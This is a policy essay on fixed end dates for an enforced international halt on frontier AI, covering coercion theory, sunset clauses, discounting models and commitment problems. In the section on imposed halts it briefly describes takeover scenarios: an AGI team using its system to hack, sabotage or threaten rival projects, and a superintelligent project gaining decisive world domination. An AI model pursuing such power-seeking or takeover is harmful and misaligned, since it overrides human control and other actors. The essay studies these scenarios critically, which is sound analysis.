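# Fixed End Dates as Reassurance to Actors Restrained by an AI Halt

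## Halts, end dates and the actors they restrain

A halt on advanced AI is an enforced stop or cap on developing AI beyond some level. Detailed proposals tend to cap the computing power developers may use to train a system, since large stocks of specialised chips are hard to hide. Such a cap slows the technology without freezing it, because better data and algorithms keep raising what developers can do with the same chips (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Any such framework would have to restrain some companies and governments that would rather carry on. Telling them at the start what day the halt will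 end might reduce their resistance.

Suppose that in January 2027 a coalition tells a government to stop all work on the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, for five years. Inspectors will watch its data centres, and sanctions will follow if it refuses. On 1 January 2032 the halt lapses and the government may start again. The government can check much of this offer now, by counting the inspectors and estimating what the sanctions would cost, but it cannot check whether the coalition will let the halt lapse in 2032. If the coalition keeps the date, a government that complies loses five years of work, but if the coalition finds a reason to extend the halt, that government may lose the technology altogether. A government that expects an extension has far more reason to fight.

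In this example, the coalition is the power holder, meaning the state, group of states, company or body that enforces the halt and could prolong it. The government is the restrained actor, because the halt stops it from doing what it would otherwise do. A company can also be a restrained actor.

The coalition's promise about 2032 is an assurance, a term from the study of coercion. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that a coercive demand needs a credible threat to punish defiance and an equally credible assurance of restraint if the target complies. They build on the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1966 that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also hears "And if you stop I won't". The target therefore has to estimate how likely the challenger is to punish resistance and how likely it is to leave the target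 alone after compliance.

Schelling thought it harder to give the assurance when demanding that someone move than when demanding that they stay put. A person who obeys an order to move back a mile has to believe that no order for a second mile will follow, and little except a long record of kept promises can show that in advance. A five-year halt raises the same problem, because the actors it restrains have to believe that it won't be extended into a sixth year.

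Reneging means breaking the promise to end the halt. A power holder can do it openly, by announcing that the cap stays, or quietly, by letting the cap lapse on the promised date but keeping its effects through other means, such as chip export controls or a licence that no rival can obtain. A calendar date makes open reneging easy to spot but does much less against the quiet kind. Libya, an example cited by Cebul and colleagues, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a promise without a date has been broken. Before dismantling his nuclear programme in 2003, Muammar al-Gadhafi obtained assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. The United States intervened militarily against his regime in 2011, yet Cebul and colleagues write only that it "arguably" reneged.

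A restrained actor may end up worse off even if the power holder keeps its word, because others can gain ground during the halt or turn an existing lead into a lasting one. An actor's lost position is the standing it loses this way and does not regain. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Americans have the opposite worry, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that their proposal would give up the American lead.

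### Mutual halts and imposed halts

What a promise about year six is worth depends heavily on what the restrained actor could do if the power holder broke it.

In a mutual halt, rivals stop together and each can punish the other, so each is both a power holder and a restrained actor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the AI developer Anthropic on what this would take. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had really stopped. Proposals differ on the means of punishment. Under Plan A, a scheme for a verified deal between the United States and China, each side could hold kill switches over computing capacity that the other builds after the deal, according to the summary in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan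 to change the ending*. Finke assumes, more pessimistically, that nobody has such a switch and that great powers comply mainly to protect their reputations.

In Finke's version, neither side can prolong the halt alone. If one refuses to let it lapse, the other resumes its work, and the first loses the restraint it wanted to keep. Kill switches complicate this, because a rival able to destroy new chips when a deal breaks down could in principle also destroy them after the deal has expired.

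In an imposed halt, an actor with an overwhelming lead stops the others, who have no comparable way to retaliate. Writers on AI risk would call a successful one a "pivotal act", which the glossary entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum, defines as a good event that decisively settles a win or makes one much more likely. *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022), a critique of the idea, describes the relevant version, in which a team that has built artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at human level across cognitive work) uses it to shut down every other AGI project through hacking, destroying hardware, media campaigns or threats.

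Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its author labels as work in progress, describes a scenario in which the first project to build AGI uses it to reach superintelligence quickly. That gives the project a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination, and it can then block other developers by sabotage, persuasion or force. The note calls all this speculative, and says the project gets there "unless quickly checked by other actors". Once the lead is complete, those actors may have to comply whether or not they believe the halt will end on schedule, so reassuring them is of practical use earlier, while they can still act.

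A single agreement can be mutual for some actors and imposed on others, so whether a halt is mutual depends on which power holder and which restrained actor are involved. In the plan by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China verify each other's compliance, and their coalition uses sanctions and, if necessary, disruption against states that stay outside. China could answer a broken promise in kind, but a middle-sized state with a promising AI programme could not. A halt can also begin under pressure and become reciprocal later, as in Salib's proposal that the United States threaten to restrict trade to bring China into a mutual deal.

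### What a restrained actor can do instead of accepting

An actor that expects a halt has a reason to race ahead before the halt begins. *Pivotal Act Intentions* argues that a company known to be planning to shut down its competitors by force turns the field into a winner-takes-all contest, in which the competitors take more risks and fear for their physical safety. Forethought expects something similar of states that see a world government forming without them. They might cut corners on safety or steal the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

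A restrained actor can evade the halt once it is in force. Scher and colleagues would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a high-end AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a serious covert project would have to hide many times that number. But the longer a pause lasts, the greater the risk that someone secretly builds superintelligence, according to *A Short Summary of AI 2040*. Proposed halts range from about three months, for the interim deal in *The Scramble*, a 2026 forum post, to the decades that Scher and colleagues think might be necessary.

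Actors could evade a halt openly by moving money or people abroad. Dean Ball, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?*, asks whether a deal between only the United States and China would need capital controls to stop American investors from funding chip plants and laboratories elsewhere, and whether the government would have to revoke researchers' passports. He notes that such measures are common in autocracies.

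Restrained actors could also turn to sabotage or force. *Pivotal Act Intentions* lists methods a team could use to shut down its rivals, and a rival could use most of them to cripple the team or the inspectors' equipment. Forethought includes missile or air strikes ("kinetic strikes") among the drastic steps that excluded states might take. Short of strikes, those states could threaten war or withhold components that chip-making depends on, and demand access to the leading model in return for backing down.

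The quiet option is to join the agreement, comply and lobby. A member state may have a vote and its own inspectors, and it can argue throughout the term for the halt to end early or on time. Finke expects interested parties to organise their pressure on the renewal decision around the approaching expiry date. Developers who feel sure that the halt will lapse can also use its last months to prepare to expand. For the power holder, this option is still much the best of the five responses, and an end date is meant to move actors towards it.

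States and companies have different options. A company has no army, and its government can monitor it and take it over, which is why Forethought thinks a private firm is less likely than a state-led project to end up ruling others. A company can realistically move fast, relocate, sue or lobby. It usually faces its own government, and the promise it has to judge is usually a statute. Courts can enforce a statute until the legislature changes it, but no court has comparable authority over a great power.

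A state can outlast a five-year halt, but a company that has borrowed heavily against future AI revenue may not. An end date does little to reassure a company that expects to go bankrupt before then. Still, a government that halts its own companies also hurts itself, since roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios.

Restrained actors do not necessarily oppose a halt. According to Axios, the petitioners complained that competitive pressure prevents any one laboratory from slowing down alone. An actor in that position objects to stopping while others continue, but may welcome a halt that binds everyone.

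### Three ways a halt can end

Each of these clauses could stand in an agreement that begins in January 2027:

- A fixed end date: "This halt ends on 1 January 2032 unless the parties vote to renew it."
- A review date: "By 1 January 2032 the parties will meet to consider whether to change this halt."
- A condition-based ending: "This halt ends when the expert council finds that developers can build more advanced AI safely."

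Lawyers call a fixed end date in a statute a sunset provision. *There Goes the Sun* (Knee Regulatory Research Center, 2026) defines it as a provision that sets a date on which a law, agency or programme expires unless lawmakers formally renew it. In *Federal Sunset Proposals*, McMurtry (2002) divides the typical sunset into a threat of termination, which forces lawmakers to act, and a framework for evaluating the programme's performance. A review date provides for evaluation without the threat of termination.

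An end date and a review deadline can look almost alike on paper. The International Whaling Commission has used both in the same set of rules. Its 1982 moratorium, in *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero for the 1985/86 and 1986 seasons "and thereafter", and committed the Commission to a comprehensive assessment "by 1990 at the latest". The clause did not raise the limits in 1990 or in any other year. A separate prohibition, in the Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* (1989), would end if the Commission did nothing: "This prohibition will apply until 24 October 1992 unless the Commission decides otherwise."

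A fixed end date requires those who want the halt to continue to win agreement, while a review date places that burden on those who want it to end. In a council of two states that can act only unanimously, either state can end the halt on a fixed end date by declining to renew it. If the date is only a review date, either state can keep the halt in place by declining to change it. A restrained actor that mistakes a review date for an expiry date therefore gives up what it was bargaining for, and a power holder that presents one as the other risks a later accusation of bad faith. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, which studied US states, likewise found sunsets most effective when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice.

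A fixed end date is only a default, and whoever controls renewal can override it without breaking any rule. To a restrained actor with no vote, a lawful renewal feels much like a broken promise. Renewal can also be the plan from the beginning. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) recounts that the US tax cuts of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2010, and that their backers began trying to undo the expiry almost as soon as they had passed the law.

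A condition-based ending fails differently, because somebody has to judge whether the condition holds. Ball asks who that would be, and what happens if the parties disagree. A 2025 public statement quoted by Scher and colleagues calls for a ban on superintelligence that would lift only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, along with strong public support. Two governments could argue for years over whether that consensus exists, but not over whether a fixed end date such as 1 January 2032 has arrived.

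A fixed end date gives no information about danger. Finke grades a fixed time limit high on verifiability, meaning that everyone can tell when it has been reached, and low on accuracy, meaning that reaching it is little evidence that anyone has dealt with the risk. Progress in safety research is graded high on accuracy and medium on verifiability. A restrained actor might find a date reassuring because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, but that should worry anybody who wanted the halt for safety's sake.

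### Two claims about the date

The case for a fixed end date as reassurance rests partly on the claim that restrained actors will accept a halt more readily with an end date than without one. Experience in legislatures offers some support. Lord Norton of Louth, in the foreword to the study by Molloy and colleagues, writes that sunset clauses help controversial laws to pass by easing critics' fear that the measures will be permanent. But unlike actors restrained by an AI halt, those critics sit in the parliament that will vote on renewal and do not risk an air strike if they refuse consent.

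The other claim is that an end date still lowers resistance when the power holder can renege. Coercion theory gives reason to doubt this. Cebul and colleagues argue that greater relative power makes a challenger's threats more believable but its assurances less so, because a stronger challenger can more easily make further demands. The actor best able to enforce a halt on everyone would then be the one whose end date others had least reason to trust. No one has yet enforced a dated halt on advanced AI against unwilling states, so the evidence on both claims has to come from theory and from dated promises in other fields.

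## When a known end date makes acceptance the better choice

A restrained actor can compare what it expects to lose by accepting a halt with what it expects to lose by resisting. A believable end date reduces the expected loss from accepting. The size of that reduction depends on the length of the halt, the actor's patience and, above all, whether the actor trusts the promise. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how these factors interact and are not estimates of what anyone would lose in an AI halt.

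### The acceptance calculation

Suppose an actor loses c = 10 units a year under a halt and discounts future losses at r = 5% a year, so that a loss one year away weighs about 5% less than the same loss today. The total discounted loss is c(1 − e^(−rT))/r for a halt of T years and c/r for a halt that never ends. The actor therefore loses 200 units under a permanent halt and 44.2 under a five-year halt, in present value. The difference, about 156 units, is the present value of everything the actor would lose after year five, and it is the most that a five-year end date can reduce the actor's loss.

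The actor still has to estimate the probability q that the power holder will keep the date. If the power holder reneges, the actor expects the halt to be permanent, for a loss of 200. Let R, the expected loss from resisting, be 100. This includes sanctions, military damage and the chance that resistance fails and the halt happens anyway. The expected loss from accepting is 44.2q + 200(1 − q), which is no more than 100 only if q is at least about 0.64. An actor that gives the promise a 60% chance of being kept will therefore resist, even though its loss from a five-year halt would be less than half its loss from resisting.

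If the actor also loses a position worth 40, whether or not the halt ends on time, its total loss is 84.2 from a five-year halt and 240 from a permanent one. The lowest acceptable q then rises to about 0.90. Few governments would put that much trust in a rival's promise about events five years away.

If the lost position is worth more than about 56, the actor loses more from even a five-year halt that certainly ends on time than from resisting, so it refuses however credible the date is. Making the promise firmer would not change this. A power holder facing such an actor would do better to shorten the halt, pay compensation or stop others from gaining ground in the meantime. Shortening the halt helps a good deal, since the actor loses only 19 from a two-year halt, before counting any lost position.

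A date also has to raise the actor's estimate of its chance of release enough to make complying the better choice, and it may do this for only a few actors. Suppose an actor would put the chance of release after about five years at 50% without a date in the agreement, and a written date raises this to 70%. Its expected loss from accepting falls from 122 to 91, and it switches from resisting to complying. An actor that already put the chance at 70% would have complied without the date, and one whose estimate rises from 20% to 50% still resists.

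Experiments on public opinion also suggest that the effect is inconsistent. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, asked Israeli respondents whether the security service should be allowed to use physical means of interrogation. When each respondent saw only one version of a new policy, 60% approved a temporary measure and 55% a permanent one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When respondents chose among all the options, 44% chose a temporary measure, 18% chose a permanent one and 39% rejected the policy. In two of the experiments, about 11% of those who had refused a longer or unlimited measure accepted a shorter one.

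These respondents, like legislators, were approving a restriction on other people, so their answers may not support proposing the permanent halt first to the actors it would restrain. They were also more willing to extend a measure already in force (75%) than to approve a new one (59%), which gives a restrained actor some reason to lower its estimate of q.

### What certainty is worth

The same calculation suggests that restrained actors would not value certainty for its own sake. If a halt has the same chance of ending at every moment and lasts five years on average, its length follows an exponential distribution and its expected cost is c/(r + 1/5), or 40. A halt lasting exactly five years costs 44.2, so an actor that discounts the future and is not averse to risk should prefer the random end date.

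The reason is easier to see with a coin toss between no halt (heads) and a ten-year halt (tails), which again gives an average length of five years. Compared with a fixed five-year halt, heads saves the actor five early years, which weigh heavily, while tails adds five later years, which count for less because of discounting. The average loss is about 39.

Economists study such choices as time lotteries, in which the prize is fixed and its date is random. The end of a halt resembles one, because the actor then recovers an activity worth 200 to it. Under the standard theory of discounting, people should always prefer a random date to a known date equal to its average. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience*, tested this with real payments and found that almost none of their subjects always chose the random date.

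Few of the experiment's subjects consistently preferred certain dates to uncertain ones. According to *Monotone additive statistics* (2021), a theoretical paper that revisits the experiment, only 12.4% were risk-averse in all five of their choices, 2.9% were risk-seeking in all five, and the rest mixed the two. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on governments, so a power holder cannot assume that a restrained actor will value a certain date for its own sake.

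For an actor that dislikes risk, the ranking can reverse. Suppose it weighs each possible loss by its square, so that a loss of 80 is four times as bad as a loss of 40. It then regards the lottery as equivalent to a certain loss of about 52, or a guaranteed halt of six years, and prefers the five-year date. The lottery carries a one in sixteen chance that the halt lasts more than about 14 years, by which time the actor has lost more than it would have by resisting. A fixed date removes that possibility if the power holder keeps to it.

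In a mutual halt, an end date can also limit how long an honest party is exposed to a rival that cheats. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country six months ahead of a follower. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of a pause, it needs about 12 months to overtake the leader, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. A restart scheduled before then lets the leader resume work while it is still ahead. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, and after two years a cheating follower would need less than six months to overtake the leader. A distant date therefore gives the leader little of this protection until the end is close.

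The lottery comparison also makes undated halts look better than they are, because no government is proposing to end a halt by lottery. The power holder usually has a large say over when an undated halt ends, and may have the most reason to prolong it just when a rival is ready to catch up. It can also demand something in return for a restart. A fixed date removes that discretion, provided the power holder cannot simply ignore it. A lottery nobody could rig would remove it equally well, so this benefit to the actor comes from nobody choosing when the halt ends rather than from knowing the date.

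Knowing the exact end date does help actors plan. A government that expects to restart on 1 January 2032 can time the opening of a power station and keep its researchers employed on permitted work until then. A company can sign a data-centre lease that begins that week. Neither can do this if it knows only the average expected end date. Better planning lowers c because the actor wastes less during the halt, and it may also reduce the lost position if the actor can restart quickly.

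### Patient states and impatient companies

These results depend heavily on the discount rate, and the 5% used so far is a middling figure for a state. *Circular A-4* (2025), an article on the US government's guidance for cost-benefit analysis, describes a revision that cut the central rate from 3% to 2% and dropped a separate 7% rate based on the return on capital. Kenkel recounts that a new administration has since rescinded the revision and restored the 2003 guidance. Officials set those rates for regulations, and nobody knows what rate a government would apply to a contest over AI.

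Companies tend to demand quicker returns. In *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) collected the discount rates that large companies disclose on calls with analysts. On average, these were three percentage points above the companies' cost of capital, the return their lenders and shareholders require. The gap was wider at companies with tight finances or unusual risks, and a frontier AI developer may well have both. The table assumes a rate of 15% for such a company. Every row keeps c at 10, T at five years and R at 100.

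| Actor | Cost of permanent halt | Cost of five-year halt | Lowest q at which it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| State, r = 3% | 333 | 46.4 | 0.81 |
| State, r = 5% | 200 | 44.2 | 0.64 |
| State, r = 5%, lost position of 40 | 240 | 84.2 | 0.90 |
| State, r = 7% | 143 | 42.2 | 0.43 |
| Company, r = 15% | 66.7 | 35.2 | Accepts even a permanent halt |

A patient state gains the most from an end date because it cares about the decades after year five. It is also the hardest to convince, because it cares just as much about losing those decades if the power holder reneges. The state needs to be 81% sure of the promise at a 3% discount rate, but only 43% sure at 7%. A rival's long-term outlook may therefore make it suspicious of the promise, even if the power holder is counting on that outlook to make it cooperate.

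For the company, the gap between a permanent and a five-year halt is only about 31, compared with 156 for the state at 5%. With R at 100, the company accepts the halt with or without an end date. Real companies can often resist for less, by moving abroad or going to court. If resisting costs 50, the company accepts a five-year halt when q is at least 0.53. If it costs 30, the company refuses even if it fully believes the date. So the date changes the company's decision only over a narrow range of resistance costs.

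Even the benefit of 31 depends on the company still existing in year five. A firm with two years of cash and no prospect of raising more loses everything under either halt, so the date is worth almost nothing to it. If the company sees a one in three chance of surviving until the restart, the benefit shrinks to about 10. A one-year halt, however, would cost the company about 9 and end while it still had cash.

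OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known American developers, entered December 2026 in different financial positions. OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026). Its quarterly operating loss was $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*, 2026). Anthropic still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to its filing for a stock-market listing (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

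A halt might not exhaust either company's cash. If it stopped only the training of more capable models, each company could keep selling its existing models and would save part of its research budget. Its contracts for chips and data centres would be harder to escape. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI told investors in July 2026 to expect a computing bill of $856 billion. Companies sign such contracts expecting better models and far higher sales, and a five-year halt would disrupt those plans even if it ended on the promised day.

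Whether a company reaches the date therefore depends on its investors, who make their own estimate of q. An investor who trusts the date might lend against revenue from 2032 onwards. One who doubts it, or whose own fund has to return money before then, will want to withdraw when the halt begins, and the company may fail before it learns whether the power holder would have kept its word. Investors might be nervous because, on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic tells them that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

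Researchers can leave faster than investors. Some joined to work on models that the company may not build for five years, and if much of their pay is in shares, its value depends on those same models. A company could tie bonuses to the restart date, which it couldn't do with an open-ended halt, but a mid-career researcher may still not want to wait. Governments have less of this problem because they can move specialists into permitted research and pay them from taxes.

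This makes it hard for the power holder to satisfy both a state and its leading company. An end date five years away may reassure a patient state but not the company, which will then press its government to resist. A series of short halts would suit the company better, but each renewal would revive the state's fear that the series will never end.

### What the calculation leaves out

The analysis so far has treated the halt as a pure loss for the actor. In Gan's model, both countries gain from a mutual pause because the risk of catastrophe falls and they spend less on development. With his illustrative figures, each country values an unrestrained race at 1.0 and a mutual pause at 2.5. Of the 1.5 gain, 0.9 comes from lower risk and 0.6 from saved spending. An actor that saw the halt this way might want it with or without an end date, and would worry mainly that the other side was cheating.

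Danger can also reverse the effect of patience. In the acceptance calculation, a patient actor is harder to win over because the halt is the only threat to its future. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A lower discount rate makes restraint easier to sustain in this model, because a patient firm has more future profit to protect. Which effect is stronger in practice depends on how dangerous the actor believes AI to be.

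A state that fears AI can add that fear to its cost of resisting. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe when states race, a figure drawn from surveys of researchers. It finds that a moratorium can serve each state's own interest if the state considers losing control of AI bad enough. Suppose that resisting exposes the baseline state to the same 15% risk, and that the state counts a catastrophe as a loss of 400, twice the cost of a permanent halt. R then rises from 100 to 160, and the lowest acceptable q drops from 0.64 to about 0.26. If the state fears AI enough to push R above 200, it will accept a permanent halt.

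Some developers already describe such dangers. Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). According to Mowshowitz, the company still doesn't intend to slow down alone.

An actor that fears AI may also dislike the end date, because the danger could return when the halt ends. Gan estimates that a two-year mutual pause with continued safety research leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish developing the technology then makes it safe for everyone. If the other country carries on regardless, the chance is 79%. These figures come from an illustrative model, but they show why a frightened government might ask what happens after the restart before asking whether the date is firm.

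The actor's loss probably isn't the same for every year of the halt either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that a pause delays the end of AI development by less than its own length if computing power keeps growing in the meantime. Under Gan's assumptions, in which the final stretch of development takes 18 months at full speed and research capacity doubles every year, a five-year pause at the start delays the finish by about 43 months. The actor recovers part of the lost time only if the halt lets it keep adding chips.

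Other considerations make long halts worse than the calculation implies. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people now alive and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On many of his assumptions, the best course includes at most a brief pause. A government that shared this view would count deaths during a halt as a reason against it, and would find a five-year halt hard to accept even if it were sure of the end date.

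The calculation also treats acceptance as a single decision, but a state that complies at first can change its mind later. Gan finds that a voluntary pause becomes harder to sustain as growing computing power makes cheating quicker, because the parties must pay for more monitoring. In his main example, the pause is sustainable for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. A state might therefore sincerely accept a five-year halt and still have good reason to abandon it in the third year.

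Status and domestic politics are hard to express as a yearly cost. A government may find it humiliating to take orders from a rival, and an end date does little to change that, although it lets the government tell its public that the halt is temporary. A leader facing an election in two years may see no personal benefit in a restart in year five, and so may discount the future more like the company in the table than like the state. The leader's opponents can campaign against the halt from its first day.

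## How a date can bind more than a promise

In the acceptance calculation, a restrained actor's choice depends on q, its estimate of the chance that the power holder will let the halt end on time. Writing an end date into the agreement may not raise q much. In 1617 James I of England borrowed nearly £100,000 from London lenders for one year at 10%. At the end of the year he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They were not repaid until 1628, according to *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989). The due date made it clear when the king had broken his word, but the lenders could not make him pay.

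A date binds more than a promise only if the power holder could not extend the halt or would lose a great deal by doing so. Arranging this in advance is called precommitment, which means acting now to remove or penalise one's own later options.

### Tying one's own hands

Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why anyone would want fewer options. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not go higher, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any price above $16,000 would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would walk away, and the seller knows it.

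Schelling applied the same reasoning to promises. Companies have a legal right to be sued, and without it few people would lend to them or sign contracts with them. If nobody can do anything to a power holder in 2032, its promise about 2032 is about as reliable as a contract with a company that can't be sued.

The person making the promise must also be unable to cancel the arrangement. If the buyer makes his bet with a brother who would never collect, the seller has no reason to take the bet seriously.

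The social theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard image of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster doubted that the image fits whole societies, because people who write constitutions often mean to bind their opponents and successors rather than themselves, and a society has no outside party to enforce its commitments.

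Leaders who promise in 2027 that an AI halt will end in 2032 may have left office by then, and their successors may regard the date as their predecessors' mistake. If a power holder is strong enough to stop everyone else's AI work, there may also be nobody who can hold it to its promise. A coalition is better placed than a single state to keep the promise, because members that want the halt to end can hold the others to the date.

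### Why a sincere promise can still fail

A power holder might mean what it promises in 2027 and still extend the halt in 2032. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed how this happens even to competent, well-meaning governments. In one example, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it does not plan to build flood defences there. Once the houses exist, protecting them is the best policy available, so the government builds the defences. People foresee this and build there anyway. Patents create a similar temptation. Once something has been invented, society would gain by cancelling the patent, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent.

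In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, the public's first choice, x₁, depends on the policy it expects later, π₂. A government planning at the start takes account of how π₂ affects x₁, but one that chooses again in the second period ignores that effect because x₁ is already settled. The two plans agree only if expectations about π₂ do not change x₁, or if changing x₁ makes no difference to the result.

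For a halt, x₁ is the restrained actor's decision in 2027 to accept or resist, and π₂ is the power holder's decision in 2032 to end or extend the halt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the power holder gets 60 if the halt ends on time, 80 if it extends the halt, and 20 if the restrained actor resists. In 2032, the power holder gains 20 by extending. The baseline state from the acceptance calculation foresees this and expects to lose 200 by accepting and 100 by resisting. It therefore resists, and the power holder gets only 20.

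If the power holder could rule out an extension, it would get 60 and the state would lose 44 instead of 100. They miss this outcome because of a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer fails when one of them will later gain by breaking it. Kydland and Prescott's result holds even when the government and the public want the same thing, whereas rivals in AI usually want different things.

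A penalty can solve the problem as well as an outright bar can. The power holder will keep the date if it expects the penalty for extending the halt to exceed the 20 it would gain. If others threaten a penalty of 50, it will keep the date as long as it thinks they are more than 40% likely to impose it.

Kydland and Prescott recommend rules simple enough that everyone notices when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations". They suggest, for instance, that new monetary and fiscal rules take effect only two years after Congress passes them. With the same delay, a power holder that wanted to extend the halt past 1 January 2032 would have to decide by 1 January 2030, before it knew how close its rivals were to catching up.

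The exception for emergencies is harder to apply to AI, because a power holder that wants an extension will probably call the restart itself an emergency. If it is right, a binding date would end the halt when it was most needed.

### What has to be true on the day

A date binds only if the halt ends by default, others can see if it doesn't end, and someone can penalize the breach.

Whether the halt lapses by itself depends partly on how it is drafted. If the inspectors' mandate and the legal basis for sanctions both expire on 1 January 2032, the power holder has to act to extend the halt. But equipment can keep working after a law expires, so if the power holder enforces the halt with chip locks that only it can open, it can extend the halt by doing nothing.

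A fixed end date helps restrained actors tell when others openly break a promise to lift the halt, but not when they break it quietly, such as by refusing an export licence in what might be ordinary trade policy. A renewal clause can also make a breach harder to identify, because restrained actors may disagree about whether a lawful vote to extend the halt wrongs them.

The hardest part of making an end date binding is usually deterring a breach. A president's term ends automatically, and everyone notices a president who stays on. Yet Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that presidents still often evade term limits because they have overwhelming incentives to remain in power.

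### A signal to resist together

A fixed end date can make a breach riskier by giving everyone who might resist the same time to act. Suppose the power holder extends the halt in 2032. Resuming AI work is then worth 200 to the baseline state, and resisting still means a loss of 100. Suppose also that resistance has a 25% chance of success if the state acts alone and an 80% chance if others join. The expected gain is 50 if it acts alone, which is less than the loss, and 160 if others join. Each state will therefore resist only if it expects the others to do so, and if they all wait for someone else to start, the power holder gets its extension.

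*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the policing of rulers as a coordination problem of this kind among citizens. In its model, which Fearon (2006) summarises in a draft of *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, a sovereign can violate the rights of one of two groups, both or neither. Each group then decides whether to acquiesce or to challenge the sovereign at some sacrifice to itself, and a challenge succeeds only if both groups join it.

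The sovereign is tempted to rob one group and leave the other alone. But the spared group may expect that if it stands by, nobody will help when its own turn comes. If both groups think this way, they defend each other and the sovereign robs neither. Two restrained states would face the same choice if the power holder let one restart on time and kept the other under the halt.

To defend each other, the groups need to agree on what counts as a violation. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) argues that people can punish offenders without a central enforcer only if they share a standard for what deserves punishment. Hadfield and Weingast expect a workable standard to be clear, stable and open. A calendar date is about as clear as a standard can be. It is also a natural focal point, Schelling's term for a solution that people settle on because each expects the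 others to, when every government has known the date for five years.

Fearon's own models show what happens when people cannot see the same violation. In each period a ruler divides a fixed sum, v, between itself and the citizens. The citizens can depose the ruler if at least k of them protest, but protest is costly and a lone protester achieves nothing. If everyone can see the whole division, the citizens can agree to protest whenever the ruler short-changes any of them.

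Even then, the most they can get in total is δv, where δ measures how much the ruler values the next period relative to this one. At δ = 0.9 they can get 90% of the sum, but at δ = 0.5 only half. If they demand more, the ruler does better by taking everything now and losing office. Similarly, a power holder that expects the AI race to be settled within months of the end date may care little about what others could do to it afterwards.

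If citizens see only their own shares and small protests go unnoticed, the ruler can cheat them one at a time. The ruler ends up with everything unless citizens actually rebel from time to time.

Fearon (2011) argues in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* that elections can repair this because everybody knows when one is due. Citizens may not know what the ruler took from their neighbours, but they can all see that the ruler has cancelled an election, and they can agree to treat that as the signal to rebel. In his argument, election results also pool what voters privately know about the ruler's performance.

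An end date could work like the electoral schedule. On 2 January 2032, every restrained government would know whether the halt was still in force, and would know that the others knew. If the ending depended on a condition instead, the expert council might announce that more advanced AI was not yet safe. One government's scientists might believe the council while another's suspected a pretext, and neither government would know what the other would do.

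Restrained states could also make harmful mistakes under a safety condition. In one of Fearon's models, citizens judge the ruler by their own welfare, which depends partly on luck. To keep rulers honest, they sometimes have to depose one who has done nothing wrong. States policing a safety condition might likewise have to fight a power holder that was applying it honestly, or else let a dishonest one go unchallenged.

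The comparison with elections is imperfect, though. In Fearon's models, citizens accept the burden of protest partly because they fear losing their hold over the ruler in every later period. A halt ends only once, so its end date does not give restrained states a similar reason to honor their commitments to one another, though they may have other reasons, such as trade or an alliance. Election results also pool what voters know, while an end date does not pool anyone's knowledge about safety.

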